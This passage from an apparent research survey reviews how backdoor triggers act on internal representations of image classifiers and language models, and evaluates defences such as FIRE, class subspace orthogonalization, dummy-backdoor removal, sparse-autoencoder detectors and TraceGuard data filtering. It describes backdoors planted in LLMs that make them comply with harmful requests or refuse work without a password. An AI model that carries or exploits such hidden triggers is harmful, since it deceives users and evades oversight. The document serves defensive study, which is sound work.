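For fixed triggers such as a patch, the all-token version worked best in the earliest layers. This is little evidence of what the network learned, because a transformer's first step is linear, so adding the average shift there is almost the same as adding the trigger to the image. Changing the CLS token is more informative. It had no effect in the early layers, then its effect rose sharply over two or three layers. For SSBA, an attack with an invisible trigger that differs for each image, this rise came around layers 5 and 6. The triggers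 of SSBA, WaNet (which warps the image) and BPP (which coarsens its colours) reached the CLS token earlier than fixed triggers did. Karayalçin and colleagues suggest that the network can detect these subtle changes in each image patch separately, whereas a fixed trigger looks different from one image patch to the next.

A further experiment found the same direction without using $r$. The researchers searched for small pixel changes that altered the model's predictions on triggered images. In the later layers, these changes moved the CLS token against $r$, often with a cosine below −0.5. On CIFAR-100, about 20% to 50% of the images returned to their original class.

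### Correcting triggered inputs

In *Kill it with FIRE*, Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026) subtracted $r$ from the representations of triggered images in convolutional networks. They estimated $r$ from 100 image pairs at each of five positions, from the first convolution (position 0) to the last block (position 4). They tested seven attacks at a 10% poisoning rate on ResNets for CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs. The table shows how often a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 classified triggered images correctly after the subtraction.

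| Attack | No correction | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 5.3% | 91.1% | 91.7% | 91.6% | 91.3% | 78.6% | 91.8% |
| Blended | 0.2% | 93.0% | 90.2% | 78.8% | 67.6% | 50.6% | 93.6% |
| WaNet | 3.9% | 13.3% | 7.3% | 89.7% | 87.4% | 60.0% | 91.2% |
| Input-aware | 2.5% | 2.7% | 4.2% | 8.8% | 22.4% | 88.1% | 91.3% |

The best position came within one percentage point of clean accuracy in 10 of the 21 combinations of network, dataset and attack, although the paper claims it did so in more than half. The largest shortfall was 13.4 points, for the input-aware attack on traffic signs.

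The results for Blended at position 0 are weak evidence of a learned direction, because the first convolution is linear and even a clean network would show the same shift there. WaNet and the input-aware attack change each image differently, and subtracting the average shift at position 0 has little effect. But subtracting one common shift restores most images at position 2 for WaNet and at position 4 for the input-aware attack. The network must have turned many different pixel changes into a similar internal change, which is good evidence that it learned a direction for the trigger.

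Jebreel and colleagues found the clearest difference between triggered and ordinary images in the second half of the network, but subtracting the trigger often works better in earlier layers. Ahlers and colleagues explain that later layers discard the content of the image, so too little remains after the subtraction to identify the original class. For the Blended attack, the share of images restored falls from 93.0% when the trigger is subtracted at the first position to 50.6% at the last.

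FIRE, Ahlers and colleagues' defence, works without pairs, but another detector must first flag a stream of inputs as poisoned. FIRE estimates $r$ by averaging two quantities. The first is the mean of the flagged inputs minus the mean of 100 clean images. The second is the average change when FIRE blurs the flagged inputs and alters their colours, on the assumption that this damages a trigger more than the rest of the image. FIRE then subtracts the estimate at the earliest position where doing so changes the prediction.

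By the tenth flagged input, FIRE outperformed ZIP, a method that cleans the image itself with a diffusion model, in all 21 combinations. FIRE took 12 to 26 milliseconds per image, compared with at least 1.4 seconds for ZIP. However, its accuracy at that point ranged from 42% to 89%. For WaNet on traffic signs it was 42.3%, whereas subtraction with known pairs had reached 96.1%. Accuracy did not always improve with more inputs. For the input-aware attack on traffic signs, it fell from 71.2% on the first flagged input to 61.9% on the tenth.

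### Why unlearning a trigger can leave the direction in place

A defender who has recovered a trigger can retrain the network on triggered images with their correct labels. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* that this can leave the backdoor usable. Let $d$ be the unit vector in the backdoor direction, and $w_t$ the last layer's weights for the target class. A change in the image that moves its representation by $c$ along $d$ raises the target score by $c\,(w_t\cdot d)$, whatever the change looks like in pixels.

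Suppose $w_t\cdot d$ is 2 and the trigger moves images by 5 along $d$, so it adds 10 to the target score. Retraining can reduce this by lowering $w_t\cdot d$, which weakens every trigger that acts along $d$, or by changing the earlier layers so that this particular trigger moves images less along $d$. If the shift drops to 0.5 and $w_t\cdot d$ stays at 2, the known trigger adds only 1 and the attack fails, but another pattern that still moves images by 5 would add 10. The retraining data contain no such pattern, so retraining can reach a low loss without changing $w_t\cdot d$.

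Abad and colleagues searched for such patterns in ResNet-18 and VGG-19 networks with BadNets, Blend (the Blended attack), WaNet and input-aware backdoors. For each image $x$, they looked for a small change that maximises

$$-\mathcal L(x, t) + \beta\, h(x)\cdot d,$$

where $\mathcal L(x,t)$ is the loss for the target label $t$ and $\beta$ sets the weight of the second term. The search could change each pixel by up to 32/255, about an eighth of its range.

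The first tests, on CIFAR-10, used two repair methods. BAN retrains the network while disturbing its neurons. It reduced the original triggers' success rate to between 8% and 21%, but the search then found new patterns that sent 74% to 87% of images to the target class. Neural Attention Distillation retrains the network to match a clean network's attention maps. It reduced the original triggers' success rate to between 7% and 10%, but the search still succeeded on 63% to 85% of images. Retraining on the known trigger also brought that trigger's success rate close to chance, except for input-aware triggers, and newly found patterns again worked well.

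With enough freedom to change pixels, a search can usually push an image into a chosen class even if the network has no backdoor, so these numbers do not prove that the backdoor survived. On unrepaired ResNet-18 networks, searching for the target label without the term in $d$ succeeded at least as often as searching with it in all 12 combinations of dataset and attack. That term rewards movement along $d$, but $d$ may itself contain ordinary features of the target class. Running the same search on clean networks would show how much of the success is due to the backdoor.

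Abad and colleagues also tested the direction itself in a ResNet-18 with a BadNets backdoor. They moved the representations of 100 clean CIFAR-10 images along $d$, by up to 1.5 times the distance the trigger would have moved them. The average probability of the target class rose from 7% before the move to about 90% at 0.6 times that distance. This confirms that $d$ leads to the target class, but in a clean network the direction from the other classes to the target class would too.

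The argument about retraining is sound, but the experiments leave its practical importance uncertain. Karayalçin and colleagues' projection avoids the problem in principle, because it acts on the direction rather than the trigger. Searching for alternative triggers after the projection would test this.

### Confirming the geometry and finding the poison

The interventions so far require information that a defender searching for poisoned examples lacks. Karayalçin and colleagues assume full knowledge of the trigger and state that their projection is not a defence. Abad and colleagues use the original trigger to compute $d$, and Ahlers and colleagues need either the trigger or inputs already flagged. A defender who had the trigger or could flag such inputs would already have solved most of the detection problem.

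Chatterjee and colleagues call their own assumption "near-oracle", since their defender holds images with the attacker's triggers. Their method removes 78% of each representation's component in an 18-dimensional subspace. Over six networks, including two vision transformers, this reduced the attack success rate from at least 94.2% to an average of 2.07%, and clean accuracy fell by 1.24 points on average. Removing more directions did damage. On the validation images, clean accuracy was 94.0% with 18 directions and 57.0% with 100. (For the same ResNet-18 setting, the paper reports 98.4% on test images, a discrepancy that it leaves unexplained.)

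They also estimated the subspace from four types of trigger and tested it on four others. The attack success rate was 2.14% on the unseen types and 0.85% on the seen ones. The defender therefore has less need to know the exact trigger, but still needs images with other triggers that activate the same backdoor. All eight types had the same target class, so what they share could partly be the ordinary direction towards that class.

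Karayalçin and colleagues also describe a check that needs neither a trigger nor any images. It measures how strongly the early layers' output weights align with each class's weights in the final layer, and flags a class that stands out. A backdoor that bypasses the usual processing might make its target class stand out in this way. The check easily detects WaNet and BPP, is borderline for SSBA, and fails for patch triggers.

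### The linear argument for class subspace orthogonalization

Class subspace orthogonalization needs a few clean images of each class but no trigger. Yang and colleagues motivate it with a simple detector for a linear classifier whose score for class $k$ on a representation $y$ is $w_k\cdot y$. For each class, the detector finds the highest score that any unit vector can reach, which is the length of $w_k$, and flags the class if this maximum is unusually high.

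Suppose that a clean class's weights combine its own examples, so that $w_k = \sum_i \gamma_i y_i$, and restrict the search to vectors $y$ perpendicular to those examples. Then

$$w_k\cdot y = \sum_i \gamma_i\,(y_i\cdot y) = 0,$$

and the clean class's maximum is zero.

The target class's weights, $w_t = \sum_i \gamma_i y_i + \alpha b$, have an extra term $\alpha b$, where $b$ is a poisoned example and $\alpha$ is positive. This term is the sum of a part inside the span of the authentic examples and a remainder $b_\perp$ perpendicular to it. The restriction cancels $\sum_i \gamma_i y_i$ and the part of $\alpha b$ inside the span, which leaves $w_t\cdot y = b_\perp\cdot y$. This product reaches its maximum, $\lVert b_\perp\rVert$, when $y$ points along $b_\perp$.

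For example, suppose a clean class has weights (6, 0, 0) and its examples lie along the first axis. The target class has weights (0, 3, 4), where the 4 comes from the poison, and its authentic examples lie along the second axis. Without the restriction, the maximum is 6 for the clean class and 5 for the target class, so the clean class looks more suspicious. The restriction reduces these maxima to 0 and 4, which makes the target class look more suspicious instead.

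The assumption about clean classes is stronger than Yang and colleagues suggest. They say it holds for multiclass perceptrons and support vector machines. But under the usual perceptron rule, each error adds the misclassified example to the correct class's weights and subtracts it from the wrongly predicted class's weights. A clean class's weights therefore also include examples of other classes, with negative signs. If no activation is negative, these terms can only lower the clean class's score, so it still cannot rise above zero, but if some activations are negative, it can.

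### From a constraint to a penalty

In a deep network, Yang and colleagues replace the exact restriction with a penalty. For each class $t$, they learn a mask $v_t$ with a value between 0 and 1 for each unit of the last convolutional layer. They choose it so that the masked representations of clean images still lead to class $t$ while the rest of the representation does not. For a candidate input $z$, the penalty is

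$$C_t(z) = \frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\max\big(0,\ \cos(h(z),\, v_t\odot h(x_i))\big),$$

where $x_1,\dots,x_M$ are the clean images of class $t$ and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry.

The penalty can be added to detectors that search for an input or a trigger. One such detector, MMBD, looks for an input that gives class $t$ the largest lead over the runner-up. With the penalty, it minimises

$$-\big[g_t(z) - \max_{k\neq t} g_k(z)\big] + \lambda\, C_t(z),$$

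where $g_k$ is the score of class $k$ and $\lambda$ is 400. Lowering the average cosine by 0.1 is thus worth 40 points of lead. The search can still use some of the class's own features, but at a high price.

The search takes a maximum with zero so that it does not reward directions that point away from the class. Without this maximum, the detection rate for BadNets on CIFAR-10 fell from 96% to 70%. Using a separate mask for each class also mattered, particularly for attacks with mixed labels, where a single shared mask lowered the detection rate from 70% to 36%.

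### Gains over the base detectors

Yang and colleagues added the penalty to MMBD and to two detectors that reconstruct triggers, Neural Cleanse and PT-RED. Neural Cleanse looks for a small patch that sends images to one class, and PT-RED looks for a small perturbation with the same effect. For each attack, they trained ten networks and ran each detector five times per network. They chose poisoning rates close to the lowest at which the attacks still worked. The table shows the percentage of correct results on CIFAR-10 without and with the penalty, for attacks that send images from every class to the target class. A result is correct if the detector raises no alarm for a clean network, or raises an alarm and identifies the right target class for a backdoored one. The poisoning rates in brackets are shares of the whole training set.

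| Networks | MMBD | Neural Cleanse | PT-RED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 86 → 96 | 72 → 70 | 62 → 72 |
| BadNets (0.1%) | 82 → 92 | 90 → 100 | 0 → 54 |
| WaNet (5%) | 90 → 88 | 26 → 54 | 46 → 62 |
| Input-aware (5%) | 76 → 84 | 44 → 74 | 4 → 12 |
| Label-consistent (5%) | 30 → 76 | 0 → 4 | 10 → 10 |
| BPP (1%) | 0 → 36 | 0 → 18 | 10 → 10 |

The penalty usually improves detection. Without it, PT-RED detected no BadNets attacks and MMBD detected no BPP attacks, but each detected some with it. The penalty made no difference to PT-RED against the label-consistent attack or BPP. Detection is easier when more of the training set is poisoned. With 10% poisoned, MMBD with the penalty detected BPP in 88% of trials. It also wrongly flagged 4% of clean networks on CIFAR-10 and 14% on traffic signs.

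Attacks with mixed labels, in which the attacker also adds correctly labelled images with the trigger, were harder to detect. These extra images are much like Tang and colleagues' cover images. For BadNets with one source class, the detection rate fell from 96% to 70% when there were as many of these as mislabelled images, and to 46% when there were three times as many. For a vision transformer, the rate with equal numbers was 20%.

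Even after a correct alarm, a defender who has the training set still has to sort the target class's examples.

Yang and colleagues' overlap measurements bear more directly on whether poisoned and authentic examples differ. They compared images from other classes with clean images of the target class, using the features that identify the target class. For six of eight attacks, adding the trigger slightly lowered the average cosine between the two groups. With BadNets, it fell from 0.39 to 0.32, compared with 0.56 between authentic images of the target class. In these networks, an image can get the target label without acquiring the features that normally identify the class. This is hard to reconcile with complete merging, at least at the last convolutional layer.

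By contrast, the cosine rose with the trigger for the input-aware attack and BPP. For BPP, it rose from 0.26 to 0.63, close to the 0.73 between authentic images, which may help explain why BPP was so hard to detect. The direct comparison supports a difference for most triggers but suggests that some produce features similar to the target class's own.

### A hidden class under one label

*A Novel Latent-Class Attack and its Detection by Class Subspace Orthogonalization* extends the method to an attack without a trigger. The attacker adds images of a class that the network is not meant to recognize and gives them the label of another class. For example, airplanes might be labelled as cats in a training set that has no airplane label. On CIFAR-10, the resulting networks assigned the attacker's label to 93.4% of new images from the hidden class, and their accuracy on the other nine classes was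 93.0%.

The detector searches for an input that the network classifies confidently but that resembles none of the known classes. It minimizes the average rectified cosine between the input's representation and the mean masked representation of each known class, plus a small penalty for uncertain predictions. It repeats the search from 64 random starting points and, among the confident results, selects the one that least resembles the known classes. It flags the network if this resemblance is below a threshold, in which case the predicted class is the likely target.

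The test covered every ordered pair of hidden and target classes, for a total of 90 attacked networks per dataset. The table gives the AUROC for ranking attacked networks above clean ones. An attacked network counted as detected only if the detector also identified the correct target class.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | Ten classes of Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| MMBD | 0.58 | 0.60 |
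| All-class penalty | 0.89 | 0.77 |

The inputs found by a smoothed version of the search often resembled the hidden class. When the hidden class was airplanes, for instance, they tended to contain cross-shaped structures like a fuselage and wings. This suggests that the network had kept some features of the hidden class distinct from those of the class whose label it shared. But the scores are imprecise because each dataset had only ten clean networks for comparison. The poisoning was also heavy, with the hidden class supplying 5,000 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 training images under the target label. The results are therefore weak evidence about backdoors that rely on a few dozen examples.

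## Evidence from language and multimodal models

A language model takes a prompt as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and generates its answer one token at a time. It has no fixed set of classes, so the closest equivalent of "same label" is the same kind of request or the same kind of answer. A poisoned training example pairs a prompt containing a trigger with an answer the attacker chose, such as instructions the model would normally refuse to give.

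A language model also has a separate representation for every token at every layer, so researchers have to choose a token and a layer. They often choose the last token of the prompt, because the model predicts the start of its answer from there. Most studies then compare triggered prompts with ordinary ones. This test is easier than the one for image classifiers, where poisoned and authentic examples share a label. A triggered prompt contains extra or altered words and gets a different answer, and either difference could change its representation. A stricter test would compare a harmful answer caused by the trigger with a similar answer the model gave for another reason.

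### Convergence in the last layer

In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied a poisoned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that judged the sentiment of film reviews. If the prompt contained "Current year: 2024", the model began its answer with "Aha". They then planted two backdoors of their own, so that the triggers "Make life better" and "Ahihihihihi" made the model answer "What can I say".

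In t-SNE maps of the last prompt token's representations, prompts with the attacker's trigger formed groups outside the region of ordinary prompts at the final layer. The different triggers showed no common pattern at layer 17, but the old and new triggers were in one region at the final layer. Maps for Llama-3-8B-Instruct looked similar.

The model computes the first token of its answer from this final representation, so prompts that lead to the same first token tend to have similar final representations. The convergence therefore does not require a mechanism common to all backdoors. After the planting, the old trigger also produced "What can I say". Lin and colleagues call this overwriting and consider it the cause of the convergence.

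Their training objective also encourages convergence directly. It includes a clustering loss, which adds up the average squared distances of each planted trigger's representations from their own mean and from the other trigger's mean. If $V_1$ and $V_2$ are the variances of the two groups and $g$ is the distance between their means, this loss equals

$$2\,(V_1 + V_2 + g^2),$$

which is zero only if both triggers send every prompt to the same point. The loss does not include the attacker's trigger, and overwriting also occurs without it, though less completely.

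An experiment on attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens, suggests that planting new backdoors changes how the old one works. Lin and colleagues used a model with a backdoor from poisoned human feedback, triggered by "CalatheaOrnata". They disabled one head at a time by making it attend equally to all earlier tokens. Before they planted the new backdoors, disabling a head in layer 5 or 11 reduced the attack success rate by 97.0% on average, and disabling one in layer 7 reduced it by 18.9%. Afterwards, the reductions were 22.1% in layer 5, 19.5% in layer 11 and 96.0% in layer 7. The old trigger now worked through a different route in the network, so the shared route is at least partly a product of the defence.

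The last step of the defence retrains the model to answer normally when a planted trigger is present. Across three models and three triggers, the average attack success rate on the film reviews fell from 96.6% to 4.4%. In a separate test with a sentence structure as the trigger, 23.1% of attacks still succeeded. The defender needs clean data but no examples of the attacker's trigger. Drawing the maps, however, requires knowing which prompts contain that trigger.

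### Similar shifts from different triggers

In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) compared backdoors by the angles between their directions. They trained two backdoors into each model, each of which made the model comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The trigger was an inserted string, a rewriting of the request in the style of the Bible or Shakespeare, or a particular sentence structure. For each backdoor, they computed the direction at every layer from the last token of each of 50 prompts.

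From the middle layers onward, the cosine between the two directions was 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same form and 0.6 to 0.8 for triggers of different forms. A cosine of 0.6 means the directions are 53° apart, which is still much closer than chance. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the width of Llama-3.1-8B, are typically within about one degree of perpendicular.

Some of this similarity must come from the answers. The model normally refuses harmful requests and complies when either trigger is present, so both directions include the change from refusing to complying. To test whether this change explains all of the similarity, Iwahana and colleagues used GCG, which searches for a suffix that makes a model comply without changing its weights. They selected 16 requests for which the two triggers and the suffix produced answers with nearly the same meaning. The directions in which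 the two triggers shifted the representations were still more similar to each other than either was to the suffix's direction.

This experiment comes closest to the stricter test because it compares similar answers that the model gave for different reasons. It suggests that a backdoor leaves a trace beyond the answer itself. But it covers only 16 requests in one model, and both backdoors came from a single training run, so they may not be independent. The optimised suffix also adds text to the prompt, which may account for some of the difference.

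### Removing a known backdoor to weaken an unknown one

If different triggers act through the same direction, removing one backdoor should weaken the others. Iwahana and colleagues planted a "dummy" backdoor with the trigger "BadMagic" and then trained the model to refuse harmful requests containing that word. The first stage used 20,000 ordinary examples, 200 poisoned examples, 200 dummy examples, and harmful requests paired with refusals. The removal stage used another 200 examples. The poisoned and dummy examples contained different requests. They measured the attack success rate as the share of 99 harmful test requests that the model did not refuse.

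The table gives the attack success rate of the unknown backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct before and after removing the dummy. In the last row, the dummy made the model begin its answers to harmless prompts with an insult.

| Unknown trigger | Behaviour of the dummy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random string | Same as the unknown backdoor | 76.8% → 1.0% |
| Shakespearean style | Same as the unknown backdoor | 89.9% → 2.0% |
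| Sentence structure | Same as the unknown backdoor | 69.7% → 0.0% |
| Random string | Different | 79.8% → 61.6% |

Matching the behaviour mattered more than matching the form of the trigger. When the behaviours did not match, the attack success rate on Mistral-7B-Instruct rose slightly, from 82.8% to 83.8%. The defender therefore needs to know what the attacker wants the model to do, but not the trigger.

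Ordinary safety training does not explain the effect. When the defender received an already poisoned Llama model, training it to refuse harmful requests without a trigger reduced the random string's attack success rate from 83.8% to 57.6%, while planting and removing the dummy reduced it to 1.0%. The method also worked for behaviours unrelated to refusal. When the backdoor caused wrong answers to arithmetic problems, the method raised Llama's accuracy with the unknown trigger from 2.0% to 70.5%.

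The results for style triggers are less certain. Models that had never been trained on Bible-style requests complied with 72% to 86% of harmful requests written in that style. Rewriting a request in a different style may be enough to get past a refusal, so part of the Shakespearean trigger's success may not come from a backdoor.

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, tested backdoor removal across different behaviours. They used six models with one to eight billion parameters from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Gaperon families, and aimed to give each model eight backdoors. One pair switched the output to French or German, another made its tone positive or negative, a third changed it to upper or lower case, and the last produced "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". Each trigger was three rare words, such as "Jugaad Utepils Sisu".

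Training the model for 20 steps on ordinary text removed a backdoor when 1% of the samples had its trigger inserted but were otherwise unchanged. These samples taught the model to ignore the trigger. On Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German, uppercase or lowercase backdoor also disabled the French one. Removing the "Bob" backdoor left the French one almost intact, and removing other kinds of backdoor left the "Bob" and "Alice" ones largely intact. Training on text without triggers had no effect on any of the backdoors.

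All the triggers have the same form, so the model may have learned to ignore strings of three rare words, as Bouger and colleagues acknowledge. In a follow-up test, they replaced the positive-tone trigger with ten owl emojis. Removing the French backdoor then had little effect on the positive-tone one, but removing the positive-tone backdoor noticeably weakened the French one. The shared form cannot be the whole explanation, because the "Bob" and "Alice" triggers have it too.

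Bouger and colleagues attribute the transfer to similar changes inside the model. For each attention head and other main component, they measured how far a removal moved the activations on prompts with a given trigger, and how far the removal that targeted this trigger directly moved them. They then added up the differences between the two distances. The trigger worked less often after removals with a smaller total. The rank correlation was between 0.87 and 0.95 for the Llama and Qwen models and about 0.7 for the Gaperon models.

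However, the correlation does not show that the removals act on a common subspace, because the measure compares only the sizes of the changes, not their directions. Suppose one removal moves a component's activation from (1, 0) to (0, 1) and another moves it from (1, 0) to (0, −1). The cosine distance from the starting point is 1 in both cases, so the measure treats the changes as identical even though the activations end up pointing in opposite directions. The correlation also includes successive steps of the same training runs, which all start with a large difference and a working backdoor.

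### One detector for several backdoors

*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026) uses sparse autoencoders to look for common directions. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a representation as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Each number measures one feature, and each feature has a direction in the original space. The autoencoder for Qwen3-8B has about 65,000 features.

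One study ran the same triggered prompts through the original Qwen3-8B and a backdoored version, and recorded the ten features that changed most on average. It did this for three backdoors. One made the model comply with harmful requests, one made it print "WE ARE WATCHING YOU", and one made it refuse to work without a password. Five features were among the top ten for at least two of the three backdoors.

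Steering along these directions also affected backdoors that were not used to choose them. Suppressing one feature cut the attack success rate by 96% for a backdoor that reversed sentiment judgements, by 79% for one that caused unsafe advice when the prompt named a chosen country, and by 44% for one that caused refusals. Amplifying another feature on prompts without a trigger produced the sentiment error in 89% of cases and the unsafe advice in 78%, but refusals in only 1%. No feature controlled all the backdoors. A comparison with random features would show how much of the effect comes from disturbing the model in any direction.

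The detector is a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. Mahmoud and colleagues trained it on triggered and clean prompts for the harmful-compliance backdoor, using that backdoor's ten most changed features. They then tested it, without retraining, on other backdoors in the same base model. For each backdoor, they used 100 prompts, both with and without the trigger. The table gives its AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

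| Backdoor not used to train the detector | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 0.895 | 0.504 |
| Password lock | 0.814 | 0.464 |
| "WE ARE WATCHING YOU" | 0.739 | 0.211 |
| Unsafe advice triggered by a country | 0.596 | 0.730 |
| Sentiment error, by fine-tuning | 0.764 | 0.570 |
| Sentiment error, by editing weights | 0.523 | – |

The detector transfers fairly well on Qwen3-8B but does no better than guessing on Llama-3.1-8B, where the average over the five backdoors is 0.50. The published averages are higher, at 0.784 for Qwen and 0.601 for Llama. They include the backdoor that the detector was trained on and leave out the one made by editing weights. They also use the better of the random forest and a support vector machine for each model.

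The five common features were more useful for preventing backdoors. Mahmoud and colleagues suppressed the features' directions while fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on poisoned data. This reduced the attack success rate from 89% to 2% for the unsafe advice triggered by a country and from 100% to 9% for the sentiment error. On Gemma-3-4B, the rate for the country backdoor fell only from 32% to 29%.

### Backdoors or the way researchers build them

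The common structure could come from the fine-tuning settings. Mahmoud and colleagues used nearly the same settings for every backdoor in the table except the one made by editing weights. They compared the backdoored models with the original model, not with one fine-tuned in the same way on clean data. The features that changed most could therefore reflect fine-tuning in general.

The two sentiment backdoors are the best available test, because they have the same effect in the same model and differ mainly in how the researchers inserted them. The detector had an AUROC of 0.764 for the fine-tuned version and 0.523 for the edited one. Suppressing the most effective feature reduced the attack success rate by 96% for the fine-tuned version and 42% for the edited one. This is only one pair, but it suggests that the method of insertion accounts for much of the common structure.

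However, training alone does not always produce this structure. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained a model on data that linked the year 2027 to Israel, and the model then favoured Israeli answers to unrelated questions about that year. The common features barely responded, and the two features that controlled this behaviour were specific to Hebrew text and to content about Israel.

Backdoors can also influence each other when they come from different stages of training. The developers of the Gaperon models inserted the French and German backdoors during pretraining, and Bouger and colleagues added the others later. On Gaperon-8B, removing the lowercase backdoor weakened the French and German ones, and removing either of those weakened the lowercase one. But both groups of backdoors came from training on poisoned text, so the influence could still be an effect of that general method.

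A third possibility is that backdoors use parts of the model that already do related work. Bouger and colleagues describe an earlier study of the Gaperon models by Lasnier and others, which used activation patching, a technique that copies activations from one run of the model into another to find which ones change the output. It found that the attention heads activated by the triggers largely overlapped with those that normally encode the output language. Such reuse would explain why removing the French backdoor also removes the German one.

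A backdoor that uses existing parts of the model would make triggered prompts harder to detect. A prompt with the French trigger could look much like an ordinary prompt that calls for a French answer, as in the merging prediction for image classifiers. Most of these experiments don't test this, because their clean prompts are the same prompts without the trigger and get an English answer.

The results fit this third explanation best when the backdoors have related effects. The explanation accounts for the transfer between the two language backdoors and for the weak transfer from an insult to harmful compliance, but it does not explain why the uppercase and lowercase backdoors affect the French one. There is little evidence that all backdoors share a signature regardless of what they do and how an attacker inserts them.

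### From repairing models to filtering data

These language-model methods repair a model or screen its prompts, but none finds the poisoned examples in a training set. Comparing an attacker's backdoor direction with another requires the attacker's trigger. Mahmoud and colleagues' detector needs the original clean model, a sparse autoencoder for that model, and labelled triggered prompts, which can come from a backdoor that the defender plants. The removal methods need only triggers that the defender controls, though the dummy backdoor must match the attacker's goal.

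*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) filters the training data of models trained on image-text pairs. The defender has no labelled triggered examples and does not know the attack, its target or the poisoning rate. The representations come from fixed, publicly available image and text encoders, so the method can run before anyone trains a model on the data. It therefore tests whether poisoned pairs stand out in the dataset, not whether a poisoned network separates them from clean pairs.

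Li and colleagues argue that a few poisoned pairs can change a model trained on a large dataset only if they push it in the same direction. Under a first-order approximation, their combined effect depends on how often the attack pattern occurs and how well the pairs' training gradients align. An attacker can keep this effect while matching an image to its caption or placing it in a region with many similar images. Li and colleagues therefore expect measures of a pair's plausibility or local density to miss effective poison that relations among many pairs could reveal.

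One such relation is neighbour support. For image $x_i$ with text $y_i$, the method finds the $k$ most similar images and compares their texts with $y_i$:

$$S_{x\to y}(i) = \frac1k\sum_{j\in\mathcal N_x^k(i)} e_y(y_i)\cdot e_y(y_j),$$

where $\mathcal N_x^k(i)$ is the set of neighbouring images and $e_y$ gives a text's representation, scaled to length one. Suppose a picture of a stop sign has the caption "speed limit". The three nearest pictures also show stop signs, and the similarities of their captions to this one are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so the support is 0.2. For an authentic picture with similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, it is 0.8.

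The reverse calculation starts from similar texts and compares their images. This can expose a phrase that the attacker has attached to many unrelated images, even if each pair looks plausible. Either measure can fail if the poisoned pairs are similar enough to become each other's neighbours, which raises their support.

TraceGuard has four other features. Two measure how much a pair's image neighbours and text neighbours disagree. Another finds the most common phrase in a pair's text, which can help detect poison that repeats a target phrase. The last removes one phrase at a time and records the largest increase in neighbour support. Ordinary captions also repeat phrases, and unusual but authentic pairs can have extreme values, so none of the features is reliable alone.

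The method combines the features into five rankings and counts how many place each pair near the top. The point in one of the rankings where this agreement drops gives a first estimate of how many pairs to remove. The method then refines the selection using phrases that the suspicious pairs share.

Across 19 attack configurations, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of poisoned pairs and 5.4% of clean ones. When Li and colleagues trained models on the filtered data, the remaining attack success was at most 1% in 13 configurations, by their measure. They also report failures against attackers who adapt to the method, and unnecessary removals from datasets without poison.

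When poison is rare, a filter that removes 5.4% of clean pairs discards far more clean pairs than poisoned ones. In a dataset of one million pairs with 1,000 poisoned ones, the filter would remove 984 poisoned pairs and about 54,000 clean ones at these average rates. A pair's removal would therefore be only weak evidence that someone had tampered with it.

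## Tests and proofs of where separation fails

Every detector described so far assumes something about how poisoned data differ from clean data. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that any detector must make such an assumption, because a trigger may look exactly like a feature that occurs naturally in the data.

### Cats in hats

Khaddaj and colleagues added computer-generated hats to pictures of cats in ImageNet without changing the labels. A network trained on these pictures was more likely to classify an image from another class as a cat after the researchers added a hat to it, so the hat worked as a trigger. But the same pictures could have come from people photographing cats in hats. A detector that uses only the dataset must flag the same pictures in both cases. If it flags 90% of the cats in hats, it has a true positive rate of 90% when an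 attacker added the hats, but it discards 90% of a rare but genuine kind of cat picture when nobody did.

Some natural features work as triggers even when nobody has tampered with the training data. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball", and adding antlers to CIFAR-10 images makes a classifier more likely to label them "deer".

SPECTRE takes its estimators from robust statistics, a field that offers guarantees against data chosen by an adversary. These guarantees require the clean data to follow a known kind of distribution, such as one with few extreme values, but nobody has identified such a distribution for photographs.

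This argument rests on examples, not a formal theorem, and does not imply that any particular attack will escape detection. A stop sign labeled "speed limit" is hardly a natural example of a speed-limit sign, and a defender can use that knowledge, but it is an assumption about the data. A defender might also reply that it doesn't matter who added the hats, since a network that mistakes hats for cats is faulty either way. The defender must then look for features that influence the network too much and accept losing some authentic examples.

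### Existing defences and their assumptions

Khaddaj and colleagues sort existing defences by what they assume. Activation clustering, spectral signatures and SPECTRE assume latent separability. Attackers who know that a defence relies on this separation have reduced it.

Other defences make assumptions about the trigger or the poisoned examples. Neural Cleanse looks for a small trigger, so a hat is too large for it to detect. Inverse self-paced learning assumes that training on poisoned examples does not help a network classify clean ones. Label-consistent poison can violate this assumption because its images belong to the target class.

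Certified defences instead rely on the assumption that, in the clean data, features common enough to outnumber the poison are sufficient for good accuracy. One approach splits the training set into parts, trains a separate network on each, and takes a vote. Suppose 70 of 100 networks vote for the correct class and 30 for another. Each inserted example lands in one part and can change only one vote, so 19 poisoned examples cannot overturn the result. However, each network learns from only 1% of the data. Many useful features appear in only a few examples, so most of the networks would have no examples of them to learn from. Such defences therefore lose accuracy or certify safety against only a small amount of poison.

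### The strongest feature in the dataset

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, which is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. Their measure of strength is how much one more example with the feature changes the network. Let $g_\phi(k)$ be the average margin by which networks prefer the given label on an example with feature $\phi$, when they trained on $k$ other examples with that feature. The strength is

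$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k).$$

The assumption is that if $p$ training examples carry the trigger, then for some fraction $\alpha$, the trigger is stronger at $\alpha p$ examples than any other feature that $p$ examples share.

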